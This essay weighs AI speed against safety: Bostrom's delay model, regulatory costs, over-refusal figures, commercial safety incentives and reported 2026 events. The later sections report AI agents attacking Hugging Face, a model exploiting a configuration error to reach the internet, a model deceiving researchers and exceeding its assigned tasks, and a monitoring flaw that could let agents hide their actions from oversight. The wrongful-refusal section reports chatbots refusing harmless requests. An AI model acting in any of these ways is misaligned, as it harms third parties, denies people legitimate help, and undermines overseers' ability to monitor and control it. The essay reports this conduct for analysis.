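To see why, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), and each year of growth adds 0.10 to it. Society should stop using AI when another year would put as much at risk as it adds:

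1% × (6 + ln(c)) = 0.10

This happens after 40 years, when people consume about 55 times as much as today. By then society has taken a 33% risk of extinction.

Now suppose that extra consumption loses its value faster, and a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. That is also 6 today, but it can never exceed 7 however rich people become. Another year of growth adds 0.10/c, so the condition is

1% × (7 − 1/c) = 0.10/c

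Society should now stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

With the second curve, even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify a one-time risk above 14%, because it could raise the value of a year of life from 6 to at most 7. But if AI doubled the number of years people had left, a 50% risk would break even with no rise in consumption. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends mostly on AI's medical advances extending lives. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not longer-lived should tolerate much longer delays.

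### Counting future generations

In 2003 Bostrom had reached a very different result by counting everyone who might ever live. A civilization that spread to other stars could last for billions of years, which makes a delay of a few decades negligible. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up 1% of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting that long. He concluded that anyone trying to maximize total well-being should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

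He also noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 paper works out that exception in detail, so it doesn't reverse his earlier position, although it gives speed much more prominence.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that the 2003 argument concerned disasters that end all intelligent life on Earth, such as an asteroid strike. An AI that killed humanity might survive and spread to other stars. This would make up for some of the loss only if the AI's existence had value, and nobody knows whether it would. The long delays also make sense only if the danger is temporary, as Thorstad's model implies.

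Even a modest concern for future generations can affect the answer. Suppose people alive today would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk from launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for living people alone is eight months, when the risk is 18.6%. With the sacrifice, they could wait almost 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

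### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the argument for speed abhorrent. He credits Bostrom with saying openly that his paper covers only existing people, but thinks this serves as an excuse, letting Bostrom deny recommending haste while policymakers remember the surgery comparison and the 170,000 deaths. Haggstrom particularly worries about how Anthropic's Dario Amodei will interpret the paper.

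Haggstrom also objects that the model includes people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want. Bostrom does address concern for others, arguing that old people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. The model still leaves out people's desire for humanity to continue after their death, even though the people who have that desire exist now.

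It is uncertain how strong such preferences are. Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. In discussions of the paper, Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations and often leave those generations in debt. This is good evidence that people don't give their descendants equal weight, but not that they would be indifferent to having no descendants.

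One commenter on Bostrom's paper compared its 97% threshold to a deal that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in the gamble, and the paper notes that its probability of doom could stand for the fraction of people who die. Most people would find the deal monstrous. The gamble is arguably worse, because it has a 97% chance of leaving nobody, while the 3% who survive the deal can have children and rebuild.

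Bostrom answered that the threshold only shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. Both points are fair, but they make the now-or-never calculation of little use in deciding what society should do. The comparison doesn't prove that every delay is worthwhile, either. A deal that killed 1% of people to save the rest would also horrify most of us, yet patients often accept a 1% risk of dying in surgery.

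Those patients have agreed to the operation, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without similar consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Delay raises a similar problem, because people with fatal illnesses haven't agreed to wait.

An average also obscures how much people's interests differ. At a launch risk of 20%, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying in the next year benefits from a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by at least about 5 percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old needs a reduction of only 0.06 points. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. These groups have a real interest in speed,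 but a policy that mostly benefits them would still risk everyone else's life.

### Would the medical gains arrive?

The deaths count against delay only if AI would prevent them. Even if a cure takes ten years to develop after launch, a year's delay still makes people wait a year longer for it. But if AI can't do much about aging, far fewer deaths count against delay.

Suppose a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. At a 20% launch risk, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.3 points, rather than 2. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. A 20% risk is below the one-third threshold, so launching now is better than never launching, but launching later is better than both.

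Unequal access is a bigger problem for the argument's fairness than for average life expectancy. If only a tenth of people got the treatments that let them live 1,400 years, the average would still rise from 40 to 176 years, and the now-or-never threshold would be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for other people's benefit.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone releases it. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, this drop lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. He thinks such a fast drop is unlikely, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Those obstacles would also slow treatments that superintelligence invented.

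Delaying advanced AI might not delay all medical progress. A government could stop companies from training more general systems and still let them use existing AI to design drugs. Patients would then lose only the additional cures that the more general systems would have found. If existing AI can do most of what medicine needs, they might lose very little from this kind of delay.

### What the model implies for research

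The objection to delay is a strong argument for safety research. In Bostrom's basic model, if the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay raises average life expectancy by less than one year compared with launching immediately, from about 1,120 to 1,121 years. If research made the risk fall by 50% a year, the best time to launch would be 2.6 years from now, when the risk would be 3.4%, and life expectancy would be about 1,271 years.

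When the starting risk is higher, faster safety research can also bring the launch forward. At a starting risk of 50%, raising yearly progress from 10% to 90% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 1.7. People who want the benefits of AI soon therefore have a particular reason to fund safety work.

Testing has value in the model even if it doesn't make the system safer. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a dangerous system usually fails several times while a fairly safe one usually passes. The expected outcome improves in all eight of his scenarios. In one, tests lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and double the wait to about three years. In another, they show that some systems are safe enough to launch, which shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the average risk at launch. The gains range from 0.06% to 3.6%,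 and a 1.7% gain is about as valuable as raising humanity's chance of survival from 85% to 86.4%. These gains depend on developers being willing to act on a failed test.

In the model, a program that lowers the launch risk by one percentage point without causing any delay saves about 82 million of the people alive today in expectation, more than die worldwide in a year. The model doesn't estimate how much research it takes to speed up safety progress.

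On this view, capability spillovers from safety research can be good or bad. Suppose they bring the launch forward by three days. About 500,000 people die in that time, and a successful launch would save them. If the launch risk is 1% and falls by 10% a year, losing three days of preparation causes only about 70,000 expected deaths, so the spillover is a net benefit. If the risk is 20%, the lost preparation causes about 1.4 million expected deaths, so the spillover is a net harm.

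## What do safety rules and safeguards cost today?

A safety rule can cause losses much larger than the money people spend complying with it. It may keep a useful product off the market, and people may use something worse instead. These losses are easier to measure in older industries than in AI, where most of the rules are only a few years old. Economists have published well-known estimates of them for drug approval, nuclear power and data protection, and all are large.

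### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. Congress then required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over clinical testing. The number of new chemical compounds reaching the market fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

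Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, based mainly on the size of the prescription market. His formula, fitted to only 15 years of data, predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. A comparison with Britain supports him. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

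The law would still have been worthwhile if the drugs it kept off the market had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand would have dropped as they learned from experience, but it hardly did. For one year's new drugs, he estimated $0.4 million of waste in the first year, compared with $43 million of benefits. He concluded that the law cost patients about $330–400 million a year, roughly the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

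This estimate leaves out any effect on drug safety, which Peltzman discussed separately. It also assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is hard when many patients would have recovered anyway. The FDA later reviewed the products it had approved before 1962 and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many were combinations or copies of older drugs, not the new compounds in Peltzman's main estimate, but doctors had kept prescribing them for years.

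Mulligan (2022) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He adds that an assessment of the FDA is incomplete if it ignores the untested treatments people use while waiting for approval. The vaccines had still gone through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so this case is better evidence for quick reviews than for skipping tests.

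### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. The economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and transmission limits. They ran the model with and without the closed reactors.

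Coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phaseout. The study puts the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version gave a higher estimate of $12.2 billion and about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

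The €3–8 billion doesn't subtract the benefits of closing the reactors, such as a lower risk of accidents and savings on nuclear waste. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says these are hard to quantify. But if an accident cost €200 billion, roughly what Japan's government expected Fukushima to cost, the closures would have to prevent one every 25 to 67 years to justify the expense. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the policy worthwhile.

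### Apps after the EU's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted how companies use personal information. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches then fell by 47.2%.

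The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Losing only the worst half would hardly have mattered, since most apps fail. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. They don't put a value on the privacy that users gained.

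A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google had said apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing clones and apps without privacy policies. The decline began in late March, almost two months before the law took effect, with 116,654 apps disappearing in one day. Apple's store, where the same law applied, lost only about a tenth of its apps afterward, roughly as many as before.

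The GDPR did drive some developers away. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These shares are large, but they don't show that the law caused all of the missing third. The 32% estimate can't be attributed entirely to the law either, because Google was also tightening its review of new apps at the time.

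### Wrongful refusals

The most obvious drawback of AI safeguards is that models refuse harmless requests. In 2023, researchers gave chatbots 250 safe questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its default instructions, refused 38% of them outright. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 wrongly refused 0.07% of harmless requests in the company's own test. The tests aren't comparable, since the first used only trick questions, but such crude mistakes have become less common.

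Anthropic's filter against biological and chemical weapons also came to need less compute. The first version, from early 2025, ran a separate model over every conversation. In January 2026, Anthropic described a newer design that first checks the main model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and then sends only suspicious conversations to a check that takes more.

To compare costs, suppose a service gets a billion requests a day, spends $10 billion a year on computing, and costs the user $1 each time it wrongly refuses a request. If a life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that kills a million people would cost $10 trillion.

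| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Additional computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Cost per year | $3.8 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Needed reduction in the yearly chance of the disaster | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 35,000 |

The first version's refusal rate is uncertain because Anthropic measured it on only 5,000 conversations and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The dollar figures are invented, but the comparison suggests the newer filter is easy to justify for anyone who thinks AI could plausibly help someone start a pandemic. It would be harder to justify if attackers could get the same help from an unfiltered model.

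A low average can hide a heavy burden on a few users. If one request in a thousand comes from a microbiologist, and all the wrongful refusals fall on microbiologists, an overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% means the filter refuses half of their requests. Microbiologists are some of the people best placed to develop vaccines. Security specialists have a similar problem, because they often need to write a working attack to test whether a fix works. A doctor treating an overdose may need to know the drug's lethal dose, which a poisoner would also ask for.

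When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the filters. It also let customers in biology and cybersecurity apply for exemptions. Exemptions help companies with a contract and an account manager but do less for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. They also create a new risk, because an attacker can steal an approved account.

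Monitoring what AI agents do is more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% more computing, which would come to $2 billion a year on the imaginary $10 billion budget. By the test used earlier for Jones, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points, or prevented 200 deaths or $2 billion of damage to other companies. A company whose agents have already attacked another firm has good reason to think monitoring might meet that test. But the history of the biology filter suggests that the 20% figure reflects early monitoring and that engineers can reduce it.

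### The cost of complying with AI laws

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a company selling a typical high-risk system, priced at €170,000, would spend €6,000–7,000 to comply and another €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance, or 5–9% of the price in total. Customers would spend a further €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

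Those figures don't include the biggest expense for a new company, which is a quality management system, a documented process for designing and checking products. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost of setting one up at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company that sells one system would pay more than it earns from the sale, while one that sells a hundred would pay €1,930–3,300 per sale to set it up. A large company that already makes medical devices may have most of the process in place. Safety rules with high fixed costs can therefore protect large firms from competition, even if nobody intends them to.

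The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's figures in 2021 to predict that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Some of the researchers who had produced those figures replied that the think tank had assumed a typical company was doing none of the required work already. Most companies already keep some records and test their products, so only the additional work should count as a cost.

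American estimates also depend heavily on who has to comply. In 2025, California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions would cost $834 million in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules, its estimate fell to $143 million, and about 90% of the businesses covered by the original draft no longer had to comply.

Laws aimed at catastrophic risk cover far fewer companies. California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If compliance took 20 people at $300,000 each per year, it would cost such a company $6 million a year, or at most 1.2% of revenue. The leading laboratories earn many times that threshold, so their share would be well under 0.1%.

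The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and said that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready and that many countries hadn't yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, each company has to pay lawyers to guess what the law requires, and it may guess wrong. That was a good reason to postpone the duties, but it is weak evidence about whether they are worth their cost. Most of them aim to prevent unfair or unreliable decisions about individuals, not human extinction.

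### When a rule keeps the worse option in use

A person whose chatbot refuses a question can ask a less careful company's model, or download one and remove its protections, much as Germans used coal after their nuclear reactors closed and patients take untested remedies while they wait for the FDA. Refusing to give a harmless answer wastes the person's time, while refusing to give a dangerous one may stop a user who gives up easily but won't stop a determined one.

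A rule can also keep an old system in use by making its replacement hard to release. The US Clean Air Act set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep the old plants running.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in 4% of attempts to misuse it, and its replacement does so in 1%. A six-month review would lower the replacement's rate to 0.5%. With 100 attempts a month, releasing the replacement immediately leads to 12 successful misuses in the first year. Waiting for the review leads to 27, more than twice as many, with 24 while the old chatbot stays in use and 3 after the replacement is released.

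This example assumes the two models are equally capable. If the replacement is also much better at designing pathogens, one successful misuse might do more harm than all of the old model's failures. A sensible rule would therefore let developers fix safety problems in an existing model quickly and reserve long reviews for new capabilities.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned examples like these into a general argument, most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. Under the strong precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible danger even without proof that it's real. Sunstein objects that every option carries risks. Approving a drug may poison some patients, and delaying it may let others die of the disease, so the principle would forbid both if applied consistently.

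Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They worry about accidents that are easy to picture, feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and tend to trust what seems natural. A reactor meltdown stays in the news for months, but nobody can identify the people who died because a coal plant ran for a few more hours. Similarly, a chatbot that helped a poisoner would make headlines, but a scientist who abandoned a project after a chatbot refused several requests would not.

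However, Sunstein's argument is for counting all the risks, and precaution may still be the better choice once they are counted. He supports special caution about catastrophes, particularly irreversible ones, as long as avoiding them doesn't cost too much or create equally serious dangers. An AI takeover would be catastrophic and irreversible. His argument is therefore much stronger against having a chatbot refuse medical questions than against monitoring an agent that can break into other companies' systems.

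### When slow adoption is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) explains why irreversibility matters so much. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

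A sector should adopt the new technology when

α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)·Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the additional output the sector gets now, where Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is how quickly a disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The expression in brackets is the loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the new one's damage, δ, exceeds its output. The rates g_O and g_N are how fast the old and new technologies improve, and ρ is the discount rate.

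The main condition is that the damage in a sector would be at least as large as everything the new technology produces there (δ ≥ α). Switching back after a disaster is then the better choice for the sector, and being unable to do so causes large losses. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage grows as the technology improves. These assumptions lead to their most surprising result, that a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

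In the paper's main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. The first row of the table shows the adoption times the paper's formula gives if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. Each other row changes one assumption.

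| Assumption | First sector adopts | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 18 years | 43 years |
| New technology is 22% better from the start | Under 2 years | 35 years |
| Chance of disaster is 2% | Under 4 years | 14 years |
| Only 5% of sectors can't switch back | Under 4 years | 15 years |
| Every sector can switch back | Almost at once | Almost at once |

The 18 years partly reflect the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices nothing at first. But the sectors where a disaster would do the most damage should wait decades even if the technology is useful immediately. The last two rows show how much depends on irreversibility, since people have little reason to wait if they can easily undo a decision.

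Some AI decisions are easier to undo than others. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they turned out to harm learning.

The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover problems only by using it, they learn less by waiting, and a small trial would be better. The model also leaves out choices about how people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge both points and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. A good safeguard can therefore replace some delay and avoid some of the deaths that come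 from postponing medical advances.

They also show that private firms adopt the technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. One of their remedies is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors use it freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. They see the EU's high-risk categories as a version of this.

### Which safeguards look excessive?

Filters for weapons information, incident reports from the largest developers and strict security for powerful models look like small burdens compared with the harm they could prevent. Monitoring that uses 20% of computing power is harder to judge. It seems reasonable for an agent that can run programs and reach the internet, but wasteful for a model that only corrects spelling.

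The clearest excesses are refusals to give information that's in any textbook, filters that restrict approved biologists as much as anonymous users, and long reviews of updates that only make a model safer. Fixed paperwork is probably also excessive for small companies with low-risk products. Nobody has measured the total loss from these excesses, so we can't say whether safeguards as a whole are above the optimum.

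Even a large excess of safety rules and safeguards wouldn't make up for a shortage of safety research, because more paperwork doesn't produce methods for detecting deceptive models. Wasteful safeguards can worsen the shortage when they use computers or engineers that the research needs.

High safeguard costs are also a reason to do more research on making safeguards more efficient. Replacing the first biology filter with the newer one would save the hypothetical service above about $3.5 billion a year, which is more than most estimates of what the world spends on safety research.

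## Do commercial incentives and new funding already supply enough safety?

OpenAI adopted its expensive new monitoring after an accident, apparently without an order from any regulator. Some critics of further safety spending think this is how a market should work. A business that lets an agent work in its files overnight will pay more for one that follows instructions, and it will switch to a competitor if the agent deletes a database. Accidents also lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. Developers therefore have a financial incentive to spend on safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on making their models more capable. If that incentive is strong enough, donors and governments have little to add.

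Commercial incentives work best for faults that customers notice. Customers can't pay extra for an honest model if they can't tell it from one that deceives them well. They also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people, such as when the chatbot they use to write emails helps a stranger break into a bank.

### Where a selfish developer stops

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it listed on the stock market in November, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Suppose also that every $100 million a year it spends on preventing one kind of failure halves the expected damage from that failure. The probabilities and the damage from ordinary faults are invented, and a life is valued at $10 million, as before.

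| Kind of failure | Expected yearly damage with no safety effort | Part the developer would bear | Developer spends | Society should spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults in the product | $3.2 billion | $2.56 billion | $400 million | $500 million |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
| 1-in-1,000 chance that all 340 million Americans die | $3.4 trillion | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

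With ordinary faults, the developer bears 80% of the damage because customers leave or demand refunds. Its safety spending is only $100 million below the optimum, so the argument that commercial incentives supply enough safety is nearly right for these faults.

In the other two rows, the developer can lose at most everything it's worth, so it spends the same $300 million whether the disaster would cost $10 trillion or kill the whole country. This lowers the yearly chance of extinction to 1 in 8,000, which still leaves $425 billion of expected damage. Another $1.2 billion would lower the chance to about 1 in 33 million. Real safety work probably wouldn't keep halving the risk that many times, but the limit on a company's losses doesn't depend on how well the work goes.

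The developer's managers would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but one manager's life, valued at $10 million, adds almost nothing to a loss of $1.5 trillion. Managers who care about everyone else's lives will spend more on safety, and some clearly do, but concern for others isn't a commercial incentive.

A small but embarrassing AI accident could harm the developer more, through lost sales and new restrictions, than it harms the victims. Companies could then spend too much on avoiding bad publicity and too little on avoiding disasters.

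### Does outside work replace what companies would have done?

In 2026 some people in AI safety concluded from the market argument that if companies pay for safety until it stops being profitable, outside research that resembles the companies' own may only let them spend less.

In the table's example of a $10 trillion disaster, the developer would spend $300 million on safety. If a donor pays for $100 million of the same work and publishes it, the developer needs to spend only $200 million, and the total is still $300 million. The company may put the $100 million it saves into more capable models. If the donor gives $400 million, the company stops spending on safety and the total rises to $400 million, so only a quarter of the gift adds to safety.

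When four companies need the same research, a donor who funds it for $100 million could replace $100 million of spending at each company. Society would save $300 million of duplicated work, which is an economic gain even if nobody is safer. Someone worried about catastrophe will care more about what the companies do with the $400 million this frees up.

These examples assume that outside work is a perfect substitute for a company's own, which often isn't true. An outside group that finds a flaw gives the company something new to fix, so the company may spend more on safety than it would have. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the displacement. If outside work displaced company work worth 80% as much, each dollar spent on it would add only 20 cents' worth of safety, and it would have to be five times as effective to be worth funding.

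A related argument is that accidents keep safety effort near the level where visible accidents seem tolerable. Companies and governments put more effort into safety when visible accidents worry them. Accidents then become rarer, people worry less, and effort falls again. If so, outside work that prevents small accidents may just replace effort that those accidents would have prompted. A few people go further and would hold back some safeguards while AI is too weak to take over, so that the public gets more warnings.

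That last step is hard to defend, because the accidents hurt people and nobody knows in advance when AI will stop being too weak. But the thermostat is a good reason to doubt that the market will find the right level of safety, since it responds only to accidents that people see and would not respond to a system that hid its failures.

So neither argument shows that society has enough safety effort, but they suggest that donors should fund work companies wouldn't, such as theory with no commercial use or ways to verify a treaty. About 60% of the safety papers published since 2019 are about the three topics with obvious commercial uses. If companies would have paid for all of that work, donors who funded it chose the wrong projects but didn't necessarily give too much.

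### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July, according to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*. After OpenAI revealed the attack, Anthropic and Google reported unauthorized access during their own security tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

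All three companies sell to businesses that are afraid of hackers, so they already had strong commercial reasons to keep their agents contained, but those reasons weren't enough. Some of the harm fell on organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. In September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI and accused it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is the same objection economists make to externalities. The group also alleges that OpenAI switched off filters for the test and then supervised the agents too little. OpenAI told reporters that the suit was completely without merit.

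In a second case, Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reported another suit over the attack in November. If Florida won, the order could cost OpenAI far more than any compensation to Hugging Face, which isn't taking part in the law group's suit.

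The companies did a great deal after the harm. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic's six-week postponement and staff transfers followed in November.

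### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without help, so OpenAI probably gave up some sales.

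This decision is the best evidence for the market argument, because OpenAI found the problem itself and acted before any customer had the model. But customers would notice these faults. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done, and few businesses would pay for an agent like that. The decision is much weaker evidence of how the company would handle a dangerous fault that users couldn't see. It also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face and shortly before the first lawsuit, so we can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice a year earlier.

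After a short delay, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI rates the model's risk as "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry. It is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the new safeguards outweigh the new abilities or whether the release is a case of risk compensation.

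Some of the remaining problems came to light only because outsiders looked. On October 22, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't checked the fixes. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) reports that David Robinson, one of the company's safety leaders, has resigned and criticized its approach to safety testing.

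The review is a good example of outside work that adds to a company's effort. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find that flaw and might have missed it. Redwood depends on donations, including a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and could pay for its own reviewers, so the donors did save it some money. But the donors were paying for independence, because reviewers who depend on a company's fees have a reason to please it.

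### Is it enough to learn from accidents?

The events of 2026 mostly show incentives working after harm has occurred. That can be enough when the harm is small and repairable. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until next year, and Infostart reports that it cited safety concerns. OpenAI may already have lost more from the attack than everyone else combined, in which case its incentive to prevent another is strong enough, or even too strong.

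This can prevent a catastrophe only if a smaller accident comes first. Suppose that each year there's a 10% chance of an accident serious enough to change how companies behave, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then about 9%. Companies also have to learn the right lesson. Those that built stronger test environments after the July incident are better protected against a repeat, but they haven't necessarily learned how to stop a model from trying to get out.

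### The $370 billion

New donations are a separate reason to think there will soon be enough safety effort, at least in research. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $220 billion, and that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the total at roughly $370 billion, including Anthropic's employees. If the owners give away 10% a year, that is $37 billion in new donations annually. She thought the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

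Valuations have risen a lot since May. KSL reports that the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion at Anthropic's listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. If the OpenAI Foundation still holds 26% of OpenAI, its stake is worth $325 billion at the latest valuation. Together, these three sources would total $512 billion, not counting any money from employees.

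Very little of this has been donated yet. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, about 0.3% of the current value of its stake in OpenAI. It would struggle to sell a large part of that stake before OpenAI goes public. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

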